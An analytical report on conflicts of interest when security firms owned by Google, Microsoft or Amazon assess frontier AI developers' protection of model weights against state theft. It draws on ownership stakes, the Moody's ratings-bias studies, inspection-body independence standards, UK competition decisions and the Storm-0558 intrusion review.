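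Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. Part of Microsoft's money went into a February 2026 financing round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At that valuation, the full $5 billion would have bought about 1.3% of Anthropic, and later share issues would have reduced that stake somewhat.

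Microsoft may own less of Anthropic than that. Anthropic's next funding round, in May, valued the company at $965 billion, which should have produced a gain of roughly $6 billion on a stake of that size. But Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts Microsoft's gain on Anthropic in that quarter at $3.2 billion. Perhaps Microsoft had not yet invested all the money.

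Microsoft does not name Anthropic in its accounts, so they do not settle the question. It probably includes its Anthropic shares among the holdings in unlisted companies that it records at cost and adjusts when a new price becomes known. The total for these holdings rose from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion over the year. A client who asked a Microsoft assessor only about the ties named in the company's financial statements would hear about OpenAI but could easily miss Anthropic.

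Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft reported that the number of Foundry customers using both companies' models had doubled in three months. Foundry also offers xAI's Grok models, as Microsoft told investors two quarters earlier.

Microsoft also develops its own models. The October agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the agreement limits how much computing power it may use, but the limits are far above what leading models need today.

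In the passage quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic described its cloud partners as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. These four roles also fit Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft is therefore both partner and rival to each lab, though its stake in OpenAI is far larger. An assessor from Microsoft could help its employer by being lenient with OpenAI. Being harsh on Anthropic might send customers to OpenAI, but it would also hurt a company whose shares Microsoft owns and whose models it sells. Nobody outside Microsoft could work out which effect would be larger.

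Microsoft's insider trading policy, filed with its annual report, gives clients some protection. It forbids employees to trade in the shares of a customer, partner or competitor on confidential information they learn at work, and it lists security weaknesses and breaches as examples of such information. It also bans using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. A Microsoft consultant who found a weakness in Anthropic's defences could not legitimately sell Anthropic shares before the news came out.

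The same policy bans passing the information on unless an employee's job authorises the disclosure. A client would still need its contract to specify whether the findings may reach the people who build Microsoft's models or manage its stake in OpenAI.

### Amazon's teams and its two stakes

Amazon's threat analysts combine telemetry from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, with data from MadPot, a network of decoy servers that look poorly protected and record what attackers do to them. In August 2025 the analysts reported disrupting a campaign in which APT29 tried to trick people into giving it access to their Microsoft accounts.

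Amazon's incident responders have a narrower job than Mandiant's or Microsoft's. The AWS Customer Incident Response Team helps customers with attacks on what they run in Amazon's cloud, while Mandiant's and Microsoft's responders also follow intruders through a client's offices, laptops and other suppliers, where a theft of model weights might begin. Amazon is therefore a less obvious choice as a developer's sole assessor, although it would know a great deal about the work the developer runs on AWS.

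Amazon's largest stake is in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) dates the first investment to 2023. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's latest quarterly report that the company had bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, between 2023 and 2025. The notes were converting into nonvoting preferred shares. AllMind also lists an Amazon investment of $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow if the companies reached certain milestones.

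Amazon's projected 14.7% stake in Anthropic fell to about 14.5% with the listing, for the same reasons that Google's stake shrank. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two companies' combined stakes at more than $300 billion at the offering price. Amazon's stake is slightly larger.

Amazon's quarterly report also describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, which would put the expiry in May 2029. If an assessor concluded that a new Amazon data centre was not ready to hold model weights, that might delay both the delivery of capacity and Anthropic's access to credit. Both companies would therefore have a reason to prefer a more favourable conclusion.

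In February 2026, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion at once and the rest subject to conditions. The full amount corresponds to about 5% of OpenAI. OpenAI had already signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for AWS capacity in November 2025. Amazon also trains its own Nova models, so it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft and Amazon thus each own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft's larger stake is in OpenAI and Amazon's is in Anthropic. Neither company's staff would be neutral judges of the other's larger holding. An Amazon team examining OpenAI, for example, would be judging a company that Amazon partly owns but that also competes with Anthropic, where Amazon's stake is worth much more.

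### When part of the defence is the assessor's own product

A developer that keeps its model weights in a rented data centre shares the work of protecting them with the cloud company. The cloud company guards the building, maintains the machines, keeps customers' work separate and decides which of its own employees can reach the equipment. The developer decides who gets an account, what each account can open and which programs run on the machines. AWS calls this the shared responsibility model, and other large cloud companies divide the work in a similar way.

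State actors can attack either the developer or its cloud provider. They might bribe a data-centre technician, or obtain a key the provider uses to authenticate logins, as they did in the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. They could then steal the developer's model weights even if the developer had made no mistake. A Microsoft assessor who found such a weakness at OpenAI would have to name Microsoft as its cause in a report that other Azure customers would want to read.

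Many weaknesses are less clear-cut. For example, a cloud service might leave stored files open to more accounts than necessary unless the customer changes a setting, and the developer might never change it. The assessor can call this a configuration error by the developer or an unsafe default in the product. Both would be accurate, but the first would lead the assessor to recommend more training for the developer's staff, and the second a change to the cloud company's product. A reader who sees only the finished report cannot tell that the assessor had a choice.

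Changing cloud companies would not end all of a developer's ties to Microsoft. A developer can rent all its computers elsewhere and still use Microsoft's login service, run Defender on its laptops and keep its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. An assessor's client should therefore list the security firm's products as well as its owner's shares and contracts.

There is still a good argument for involving the cloud company, because its employees know how its machines start up, which technicians can touch them and what the internal logs record. Outsiders commonly get audit certificates and summaries for these lower layers, but have little chance to inspect the equipment. An independent firm that ignored the cloud company's staff could miss the place where the weights are stored. The staff are therefore needed as witnesses, but that does not mean they should write the conclusions. Microsoft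 uses both internal auditors and, in the words of its annual report, "independent third-party assessors" for its own systems.

Most frontier developers now use several clouds. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. An assessor from any of these companies would have to compare its employer's data centres with those of two main competitors, and could be too generous to its employer and too severe on the competitors in the same report. Since April OpenAI has been free to offer all its products on any cloud, so its models may also come to run on several.

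### Ties between the three owners and five developers

The table combines these findings with Google's ties. "Commercial" includes business unrelated to AI between the same companies. Amazon, for example, has bought rocket launches for its satellite network from SpaceX, xAI's owner. That is a much weaker reason for concern than a cloud contract, but an assessor should still disclose it. Where there is no known tie, the owner still competes with the developer.

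| Developer | Google, owner of Mandiant | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Commercial: rents it capacity | Equity: about 25%. Commercial: capacity, model licence, share of revenue | Equity: about 5% once fully invested. Commercial: capacity |
| Anthropic | Equity: about 13%. Commercial: capacity, resale of models | Equity: probably about 1% or less. Commercial: capacity, resale of models | Equity: about 14.5%. Commercial: capacity, resale of models, credit |
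| Google DeepMind | Ownership | Commercial: GitHub offers Gemini models | None known |
| Meta | Commercial: rents it capacity | Commercial: offers Llama models on Azure | Commercial: offers Llama models on AWS |
| xAI | Equity: about 5% of SpaceX. Commercial: rents capacity from it | Commercial: offers Grok models on Azure | Commercial: buys launches from SpaceX |

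## Deciding whether a tie disqualifies an assessor of a partner or a rival

If any tie disqualified an assessor, the security teams of Google, Microsoft and Amazon could assess almost no frontier developer. Whoever chooses the assessor therefore has to work out which ties would compromise the assessment, and how. This depends on whether the lab is a partner or a rival, because a bad report costs the assessor's owner money in the first case and may earn it money in the second.

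### Why an assessor might go easy on a partner lab

The case against letting a firm assess its owner's partner lab has four premises:

1. A damning report would reduce the lab's value or its sales.
2. The assessor's owner would bear part of that loss.
3. People who care about the loss can affect the assessment, or the assessors take it into account themselves.
4. Readers of the report could not tell that this had happened.

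If all four premises hold, the report will tend to be milder than the evidence warrants. A buyer can usually check from company filings whether the owner would bear a loss, but has to judge the rest from less direct evidence. The premise about the lab's value is doubtful for a confidential report that only the lab's managers read, but much more plausible for one that the lab has promised to publish or that a regulator will see.

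An assessor can soften a finding without writing anything false. Suppose a team finds that two engineers acting together could copy the model weights without setting off an alarm. The team could truthfully write that a government could obtain the weights by recruiting two employees, which would worry a customer. It could avoid that worry by writing instead, also truthfully, that some insider risk remains and that the lab reduces it by requiring two people to approve each transfer.

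The scope of an assessment can skew its results more than the wording of the report can. Before testing starts, somebody decides what kind of attacker to simulate and whether the attack may include the data centre or the lab's suppliers. If that scope is too narrow, an honest team can still write an accurate report, and nothing in its findings will look wrong.

### The owner's stake set against the fee

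Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and an owner holds 14% of it, roughly Google's or Amazon's share of Anthropic. If a damning report cuts the lab's value by 10%, or $100 billion, the owner's stake loses $14 billion. A $5 million fee for the assessment would be 1/2,800 of that loss, so the owner would expect to lose more than the fee brings in if the chance of such a fall were above 1 in 2,800.

The fee gives the owner no financial reason to risk an unwelcome report. A large tied firm hardly needs the lab's business, whereas a small independent firm with $50 million of revenue would get a tenth of that from this one client. Independence from the lab's shareholders therefore doesn't remove a firm's wish to be hired again, which may be stronger in a small firm than in a large one.

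But the sum doesn't show whether the stake would sway the people doing the work. They may not know its size, or may not care. If the owner is worth $4 trillion, a loss of $14 billion is 0.35% of its value, and a consultant with $200,000 of the owner's shares would lose $700. Few people would risk their professional standing for $700. If the stake does influence the staff, it more likely does so through managers, promotions and a sense of what the company would welcome.

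The example also assumes that bad news can come only from the report. If the assessor hides a weakness and a state then steals the weights, the lab might lose, say, 40% of its value. Hiding the weakness would pay only if the chance of a theft were below one in four. The owner does better if the assessor tells the lab everything in private, lets it repair the weakness and publishes a mild summary than if the assessor conceals the weakness or publishes everything. A tie to a partner lab is therefore likely to distort the public version of a report more than the private one, which makes it a greater risk to outside readers than to the lab's board.

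### What changes when the lab is a rival

When an assessor's owner competes with the lab being assessed, a damning report may send customers to the owner's products. If people who would welcome that can affect the assessment, and readers cannot see their influence, the report will tend to exaggerate. The same reasoning applies to partners, but readers are more likely to learn of the influence when the lab is a rival, because the rival knows its own systems and will dispute a finding it thinks unfair. Brundage and colleagues recommended that auditors give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which would catch much of the exaggeration. It would catch very little leniency, because a lab has no reason to complain that a report is too kind.

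The other worry about a rival is that it could learn confidential information about the lab through the assessor, even if the report is perfectly fair. To judge whether a state could take the weights, an assessor has to learn where the lab keeps them, who can reach them and which defences are weakest. It may also see how much computing capacity the lab has and what it plans to train next. If the assessor's owner competes with the lab, that knowledge could reach the owner through a shared manager, a common database or an employee who later changes teams.

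The lab can protect itself by showing the assessor less, but that makes the assessment worse. An assessor that isn't allowed to see the diagrams of the training network has to rely on what the lab's staff tell it. A tie to a rival can therefore weaken a report even when nobody at the assessor or its owner behaves badly.

### When one lab is both partner and rival

When a lab that is both partner and rival loses value, Google or Microsoft loses money on its stake but may gain sales of its own AI products. In the example above, the owner lost $14 billion on its stake when the lab lost $100 billion of value, so it would gain on balance if more than 14% of that lost value moved to its own AI products. This threshold is roughly the owner's share of the lab, which for Microsoft is about 25% of OpenAI and around 1% of Anthropic.

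Nobody can forecast such shifts well enough to know which side of the line a given report would fall on. Customers might leave for a third company, or a scandal at one lab might make them distrust all AI developers, including the owner's. The calculation also omits cloud contracts, which give Google and Microsoft another reason to want both labs to prosper.

Even if the owner's financial interests for and against the lab were exactly equal, that would not make the assessment neutral, because the two interests may affect different people and different parts of the work. A manager responsible for the cloud contract might keep the data centre out of scope, while a consultant used to the owner's methods might judge the lab's unfamiliar ones too harshly. The report would then be too lenient about the data centre and too harsh about the lab, and the errors would not correct each other. Holding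 shares in the lab also does not offset the risk of its secrets reaching the owner, since they remain just as useful to a competitor.

### Evidence from the owners of Moody's

The closest evidence on whether an owner's interest affects the people who make the judgements comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. There are no comparable measurements for security firms.

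*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines the credit-rating agency, which became a listed company in October 2000. Over the next decade, Moody's had two large, long-term shareholders: Berkshire Hathaway, which held 16.4% on average, and Davis Selected Advisors, which held 6.9%. Both also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

The researchers compared the ratings that Moody's and its main competitor, S&P, gave to each of 9,550 corporate bonds issued between 2001 and 2010. They classed 927 of the bonds as related to Moody's because the issuer had made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters. Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond removed the effect of anything about the borrower that influenced both agencies equally.

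After adjusting for the issuer's size, debt and profits and for features of the bond, the study found that Moody's rated related bonds 0.467 notches more favourably relative to S&P. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as the step from A2 to A1. This advantage saved the issuer an estimated $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond. When both agencies made the same downgrade to a related bond, Moody's took about 71 days longer than S&P.

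The ratings advantage grew with the size of the two shareholders' stakes in an issuer, reaching 0.73 notches for the tenth of issuers in which they held the largest stakes. Berkshire's companies gained more than those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's. Companies held by Moody's short-term shareholders got no detectable advantage.

Moody's does not seem to have favoured these companies simply because Berkshire and Davis pick companies that its analysts also like. Before Moody's listing, when the two firms held no stake in it, the analysts had not favoured the same issuers. The researchers also found no sign that Moody's knew more about these companies, either in the issuers' estimated risk of default or in how the market for insurance against default reacted to Moody's rating changes. They could not check the ratings against actual defaults, because no related bond defaulted within two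 years of issue.

A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method to estimate what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received if Moody's had not gone public. It found that the actual ratings were persistently higher. This supports the earlier result, but it concerns the same agency and main shareholder, so it adds little about other industries.

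In April 2009, however, Moody's downgraded its own largest shareholder, Berkshire, from the top rating to Aa2. McIntyre (2009), who reported this in *Buffett & Berkshire*, noted that Berkshire had already been on watch for a downgrade elsewhere. The decision is compatible with a bias of half a notch, which would affect close calls and timing but would rarely stop an agency from acting on something everybody could see.

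### How far the Moody's result carries over to security

Several differences suggest the effect could be larger in a security assessment. Berkshire owned about a sixth of Moody's, while Google owns all of Mandiant. Bond raters work with established models and a public scale, and a second agency usually rates the same bond. Kedia and colleagues expected more bias in complicated financial products, which are hard for outsiders to analyse and often have only one agency's rating. An assessment of a lab's defences likewise rests on confidential evidence, and normally no second firm examines the same systems, so even a bias of several notches might never be noticed.

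Other differences point towards a smaller effect. Moody's managers earned bonuses and share options whose value depended on the ratings business alone, whereas Mandiant is a small part of Google, and one assessment would hardly change the value of its managers' shares. The researchers tried to test this kind of indirect ownership with S&P, which was then a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Goldman Sachs had been a large, lasting shareholder of McGraw-Hill for only three quarters of the period. The working paper reported significantly better S&P ratings for companies in which Goldman had invested, but the published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017), described the evidence as weak. The comparison is also loose, since Goldman held only part of S&P's parent, whereas Google itself holds the stake in Anthropic.

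The study does not show that anyone at Berkshire or Davis asked for better ratings. The researchers suggested that Moody's staff could learn of the holdings from public filings or from the issuers, who had a strong incentive to mention them. Employees of Google and Microsoft can likewise read about their employers' stakes in the news. The study provides no evidence about assessments of rival labs, because neither Berkshire nor Davis stood to gain when Moody's gave a company a lower rating.

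Regulators have restricted ratings because of ownership alone. When the bank Security Pacific proposed in 1984 to buy the rating agency Duff & Phelps, the US Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the sale went through. Since 2013, EU law has barred a rating agency from rating a company if a single shareholder holds at least 10% of both. Under a similar rule for threat-intelligence firms, Mandiant could not assess Anthropic and Microsoft could not assess OpenAI, but Google's stake of about 5% in SpaceX would not stop Mandiant from assessing xAI. The 10% threshold is a convention, and the Moody's figures show no sudden change at that level.

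### Replies in defence of tied assessors

#### A reputation worth more than one client

Security firms depend on their clients' trust. A bank that hires Mandiant after a break-in gives it access to the bank's systems, and would stop doing so if it learned that Mandiant had covered up a weakness for its owner's benefit. Microsoft has even more to lose, because it also sells software to the same customers. If a developer's model weights were stolen after a favourable report, the theft would be very public, and investigators from other firms would examine what the assessor had missed.

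This is the best answer to the premise that people who care about the owner's loss will act on it. But it works only as far as others can detect the fault. If a state steals weights quietly, or two years after the report, the assessor can say that the defences or the attacker had changed. The $14 billion loss in the example is also more than twice what Google paid for all of Mandiant, so a threat to Mandiant's reputation alone would not outweigh it, though damage to Google's far larger cloud business might.

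Rating agencies have long made the same argument about reputation. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that Moody's became more favourable to issuers than S&P after it went public, especially towards clients with whom it had greater conflicts of interest. Investors relied on Moody's throughout. Rating agencies may have been less likely to lose customers than security firms are, because regulations required many investors to hold highly rated bonds. A developer can switch security firms more easily, but it is unlikely to do so because an assessment was too favourable.

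#### Staff who work apart from the owner's investments

A consultant who examines login records has no part in managing Google's stake in Anthropic, and the people who manage it may not know that the assessment is taking place. Separate reporting lines and restricted files would keep the owner's interest from influencing the report and the assessor from passing on a rival's secrets.

Separation can rebut the premise that interested people affect the work, and it is the only one of these replies that also addresses the leak of knowledge. But it has to exist and be open to outside checking. Moody's gave this answer when the Financial Times reported on the shareholder study, pointing to "a strong separation between the analytical and commercial aspects" of its business. The researchers had nevertheless found that Moody's gave better ratings to its shareholders' companies. Although separation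 stops instructions, employees can still know who owns the company. Separation also fails at the top of the firm, where somebody is responsible for both sides.

#### Professional duty

It would be unfair to assume that people who investigate state hackers would alter a finding to protect their employer's share price. Many have come from the military or intelligence agencies, and they often regard the work as a public service. Their skills are scarce, so an investigator who refused to sign a misleading report could find another job within weeks, and former colleagues would hear why.

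Professional duty protects well against a demand to remove a finding. It protects less well against a narrow scope, because managers and the client normally settle the scope before the investigators begin. It also doesn't help much with a close call, because an investigator who chooses the milder of two accurate sentences breaks no professional rule and may not notice having made a choice.

#### Knowledge that other firms lack

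The last reply is that a tie may bias the report, but the alternative is worse. An unbiased assessor without Mandiant's case history or Microsoft's telemetry may overlook the route that a state would use, and readers cannot allow for an undiscovered weakness as they can for a known bias.

The figures in the table are invented to show how this could work. They are based on the assumptions that half of all labs are secure against attack by a state and that every assessment ends in a pass or a fail.

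| Assessor | Passes a secure lab | Passes an insecure lab | A lab that passed is secure | A lab that failed is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no tie | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Experienced, tied to a partner lab | 97% | 40% | 71% | 95% |
| Inexperienced, no tie | 90% | 50% | 64% | 83% |

With these numbers, the tied expert gives more reliable verdicts than the independent beginner. But nobody knows the true rates, and if the tied expert passed more than about 54% of insecure labs, a pass from it would be weaker evidence of security than a pass from the beginner.

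An unfavorable report from a partner's assessor is also more convincing than the same report from an independent expert, because it goes against the interest of the assessor's owner, while a favorable one is less convincing. Praise from a rival's assessor likewise carries extra weight. The reply therefore gives a strong reason to use what tied experts know, but not to let them write the verdict.

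### Two kinds of inspection body

Anyone who accepts that ties vary in seriousness needs a way to grade them. ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products, installations and processes, classifies inspectors by their links to what they inspect. The standard was not written for frontier AI, but the same question of independence arises when someone inspects a boiler.

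NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by Australia's national accreditation authority, compares the new edition of the standard with the 2012 edition clause by clause. The 2012 edition had three types of inspection body. Type A bodies were independent of the parties, type B bodies inspected only for the organisation they belonged to, and type C bodies belonged to an interested organisation but also worked for outsiders. The new edition keeps type A and classes all other bodies as "non-A".

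To count as type A, a body must meet these conditions, among others:

- Neither the body nor its staff may make, supply, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar items that compete with them.
- The body may not be part of a legal entity that does any of these things.
- If a separate company does them, the body may not share owners, board appointees or direct senior managers with it, unless those people cannot influence the result of an inspection.
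- No contract or other arrangement may give such a company the ability to influence the result.

The phrase about competing items extends the rule to rivals. An inspector whose parent makes a competing product cannot be type A, even if the parent owns no shares in the company being inspected. The exception for owners who cannot influence the result applies only between separate companies, so a team inside the manufacturer cannot use it. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, also ruled in 2015, under the old edition, that an inspection body within the manufacturer's legal entity could not be type A.

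An inspection body that is not type A may still inspect. It must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and no one may inspect an item they also designed, supplied or maintained unless the inspection scheme's rules allow it. Bodies of every type must continually monitor threats to their impartiality, including their employees' relationships, and may not pay inspectors in a way that influences results. An inspection scheme can require a type A body, but the reported terms of the White House accord do not.

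This test's weakness is that it has only two results. A firm whose parent trains a competing model falls into the same class as a lab's own internal security team. The size of a shareholding also makes no difference, although the Moody's study suggests it should.

### The UK test of influence over a developer

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a scale with more steps when deciding whether it can review a deal as a merger. The scale measures how far one company can steer another's commercial policy. The lowest level that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect that policy. Next is "de facto control", the ability to decide the policy in practice, and then a controlling interest in law. The CMA considers votes and board seats, and also whether one company depends on the other for money, computing capacity or access to customers.

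The CMA applied the material influence test to Google first, and decided in November 2024 that Google had no such influence over Anthropic (*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. It had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic bought most of its computing capacity from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed a great deal of contact, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

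Google's consultation rights came from a side letter, a private agreement supplementing the main contracts. The companies first signed one in October 2022, a month after Google completed its purchase of Mandiant. The CMA did not learn of these rights until April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. An assessor's client is less likely than a regulator to find such a document, so it should ask about side letters directly.

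In its March 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged, and that this influence had become strong. Microsoft had no right to appoint an OpenAI director. Its influence came from being OpenAI's largest investor, from its control of computing capacity and from its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.

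But the CMA did not find de facto control. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 with less than an hour's notice to Microsoft. Microsoft's offer to hire him and his staff helped bring him back within days, but the CMA concluded that OpenAI's own executives and employees had also been important. OpenAI had since found other investors and won some freedom to use other computing suppliers.

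Both decisions predate Google's latest investment in Anthropic and the looser terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in April 2026. Today the CMA might well find that Google has more influence over Anthropic than it did then, and that Microsoft has less over OpenAI. The CMA decided only that it had no power to review the partnerships as mergers, so it did not clear either of harming competition.

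A more basic limitation of the test for choosing an assessor is that it measures whether the owner can steer the lab, while leniency depends mainly on what the owner would lose. These can change in opposite directions. At the time of the decision, OpenAI's structure capped the profits Microsoft could make from its investment. OpenAI's reorganisation later that year gave Microsoft a conventional stake, so Microsoft gained more from each rise in OpenAI's value while its influence over the company was weakening. Influence still matters because an owner that can steer a lab can also affect which assessor the lab chooses and how much it lets the assessor see.

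### Rights that a shareholding does not reveal

Neither test gives much detail about what cloud partners already know. US regulators looked into this when they obtained documents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes rights that go well beyond shares, though not every right exists in every partnership:

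- a share of the developer's revenue
- consultation rights, some control rights and, in some agreements, exclusive or preferential treatment
- a commitment by the developer to spend much of the partner's investment on the partner's cloud
- access to the developer's intellectual property and to data on its finances and its models' performance
- engineers from one company working inside the other
- joint design of AI chips

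The staff noted that cloud partners might use what they learn to build competing models. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and the documents they obtained went only up to September 2024. They left out or combined many details to protect confidential information, so a reader often cannot tell which company holds which right.

These rights weaken the argument that a partner's assessor would learn a lab's secrets, but strengthen the argument that the assessor might be checking its own company's work. If Microsoft already has lawful access to OpenAI's models, its security team would learn fewer new secrets there than at a lab with no such agreement. A list of OpenAI's weakest defences would still be new to the team, and more sensitive than most commercial data. Engineers who helped build a lab's computing systems might also work for the same company as the people assessing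 those systems. The inspection standard bars one person from doing both jobs, but it would let two colleagues divide them.

### Mandiant and Microsoft under both tests

Neither Mandiant nor Microsoft's security teams would qualify as type A for any frontier developer. Google and Microsoft train competing models and supply computing capacity, so the clause on competing items applies regardless of what shares they hold. Microsoft's teams were formed inside the company and could not use the exception for separate companies. Mandiant could try to use it if it is still a separate legal entity, but it would have to show that Google cannot influence its results, and Google has described no barrier that would prove this. Both firms might qualify as type A for other work, since the standard allows a body to have different types for different inspections.

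| Assessor and lab | Type | Owner's influence over the lab | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, Google DeepMind | Non-A | Full control | Judging its own parent |
| Mandiant, Anthropic | Non-A | Not material in 2024, possibly greater now | Leniency, with some risk that secrets reach Google |
| Mandiant, OpenAI | Non-A | No CMA decision, no known shares | Secrets reaching Google, exaggeration |
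| Microsoft, OpenAI | Non-A | High but short of control in 2025, probably less now | Leniency, and judging its own cloud |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Non-A | No CMA decision, very small stake | Secrets reaching Microsoft, judging its own cloud |

The inspection standard puts every pair in the same class, so the choice between them has to rest on the kind of harm and who would suffer it. A rival lab suffers most of the harm from exaggeration and the leak of its secrets. It can weigh that harm itself, insist on conditions, and agree to the assessment or refuse. If OpenAI decided that Mandiant's experience was worth the risk, outsiders would have little reason to object unless OpenAI hid so much that the report became useless.

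A partner lab cannot waive the conflict in the same way, because leniency benefits the lab. Leniency harms the customers, governments and members of the public who rely on the report and had no part in choosing the assessor. Anthropic's consent to an assessment by Mandiant, or OpenAI's to one by Microsoft, would therefore not make a favourable verdict more credible. In both cases the tie should disqualify the firm from writing the verdict, but not from supplying evidence. This applies even more strongly to Mandiant and Google DeepMind. The case of xAI is less clear-cut because Alphabet has a smaller stake in its owner. A buyer could reasonably accept Mandiant's assessment of xAI if someone outside Google controlled the scope and the final wording.

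## Checking how tied firms have treated owners, partners and rivals

No security firm, with or without ties, has published a verdict on whether a frontier AI developer could stop a state from stealing its model weights, so evidence of how tied firms behave has to come from their other work. Microsoft has investigated a theft from its own systems and attackers who used OpenAI's services, and Google's security teams have publicly judged both Google and its competitors.

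### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

In May 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of US officials who dealt with China. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations through Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador in Beijing. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of federal officials and private experts that examined major security incidents for the US government.

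When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, which is data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and log in as someone else. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the procedure caused a major outage. The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, it also worked for government and business mailboxes.

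A customer, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Analysts at the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written went off several times. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so Microsoft couldn't give it an equivalent record of the intruders' earlier activity. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

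Microsoft's own experts did much of the investigating. Its incident responders, then called DART, worked on the case from the start, and staff from DART and MSTIC later joined the group trying to establish how the key had got out. The company listed 46 hypotheses, including ones that involved an insider or a quantum computer. It had confirmed none of them when the board finished its review in March 2024.

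Microsoft had been much more definite in public. In a post on 6 September 2023, it announced that its technical investigation was over. It said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and that the key had ended up in the "crash dump", a snapshot of the computer's memory kept for finding faults. According to the post, staff had moved the dump to the corporate network, where the hackers most probably took it by using an engineer's account. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump with the key in it. It told the board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

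Microsoft had told the board early that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft knew the cause would also assume it had fixed the problem. The uncorrected version served Microsoft's interest. The six-month delay in correcting it counts more against the company than the first mistake, which may have been honest.

It is less clear who was to blame. Microsoft's Security Response Center, a separate unit from DART and MSTIC, published the post. The board did not report whether any of the investigators objected to it. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged advice, which suggests that lawyers had a say in the timing. The case is therefore good evidence that employing excellent investigators doesn't ensure a prompt public correction, but it does little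 to show that the investigators themselves shade their findings.

Microsoft was far more open in private. The board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. This fits the expectation that an owner's interest distorts public statements more than private ones.

The cloud-security firm Wiz corrected part of the story sooner, finding in July 2023 that the stolen key could give access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first described. Wiz was independent then, although it competed with some of Microsoft's security products. Google agreed to buy it in 2025, so a developer that asked Wiz for a similar second opinion on Microsoft today would be asking a rival's subsidiary.

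### Who judged Microsoft, and how Google used the result

Several members of the board worked for companies that compete with Microsoft. The report lists the twelve members who took part, eight federal officials and four people from the private sector, but does not name anyone who recused themselves. Two months later, the board's chair, Robert Silvers, said in an interview that the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, had recused herself because Google, where she runs security engineering, competes directly with Microsoft (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*).

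Silvers added that "a handful" of other members had also stood aside, but he did not identify them or give their reasons. He described the board as having seven private-sector members. If it also had seven during the review, two of them besides Adkins are missing from the list.

Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review. He co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, and left it in 2020. Members have to declare every asset and source of income to the Department of Homeland Security, whose ethics lawyers check for conflicts before each review. The report lists only each member's current employer, so readers have to trust that the lawyers judged those conflicts correctly.

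Adkins's recusal kept a Google employee from judging Microsoft, but Google still supplied evidence. The list of 20 organisations that briefed the board has separate entries for Google and Mandiant, although Google already owned Mandiant. Google's *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* described how the company had shared previously undisclosed details of a 2009 intrusion by the same attackers and of how it rebuilt its systems afterwards. The board then presented Google's rebuilt login system, along with Amazon's and Oracle's, as an example for others.

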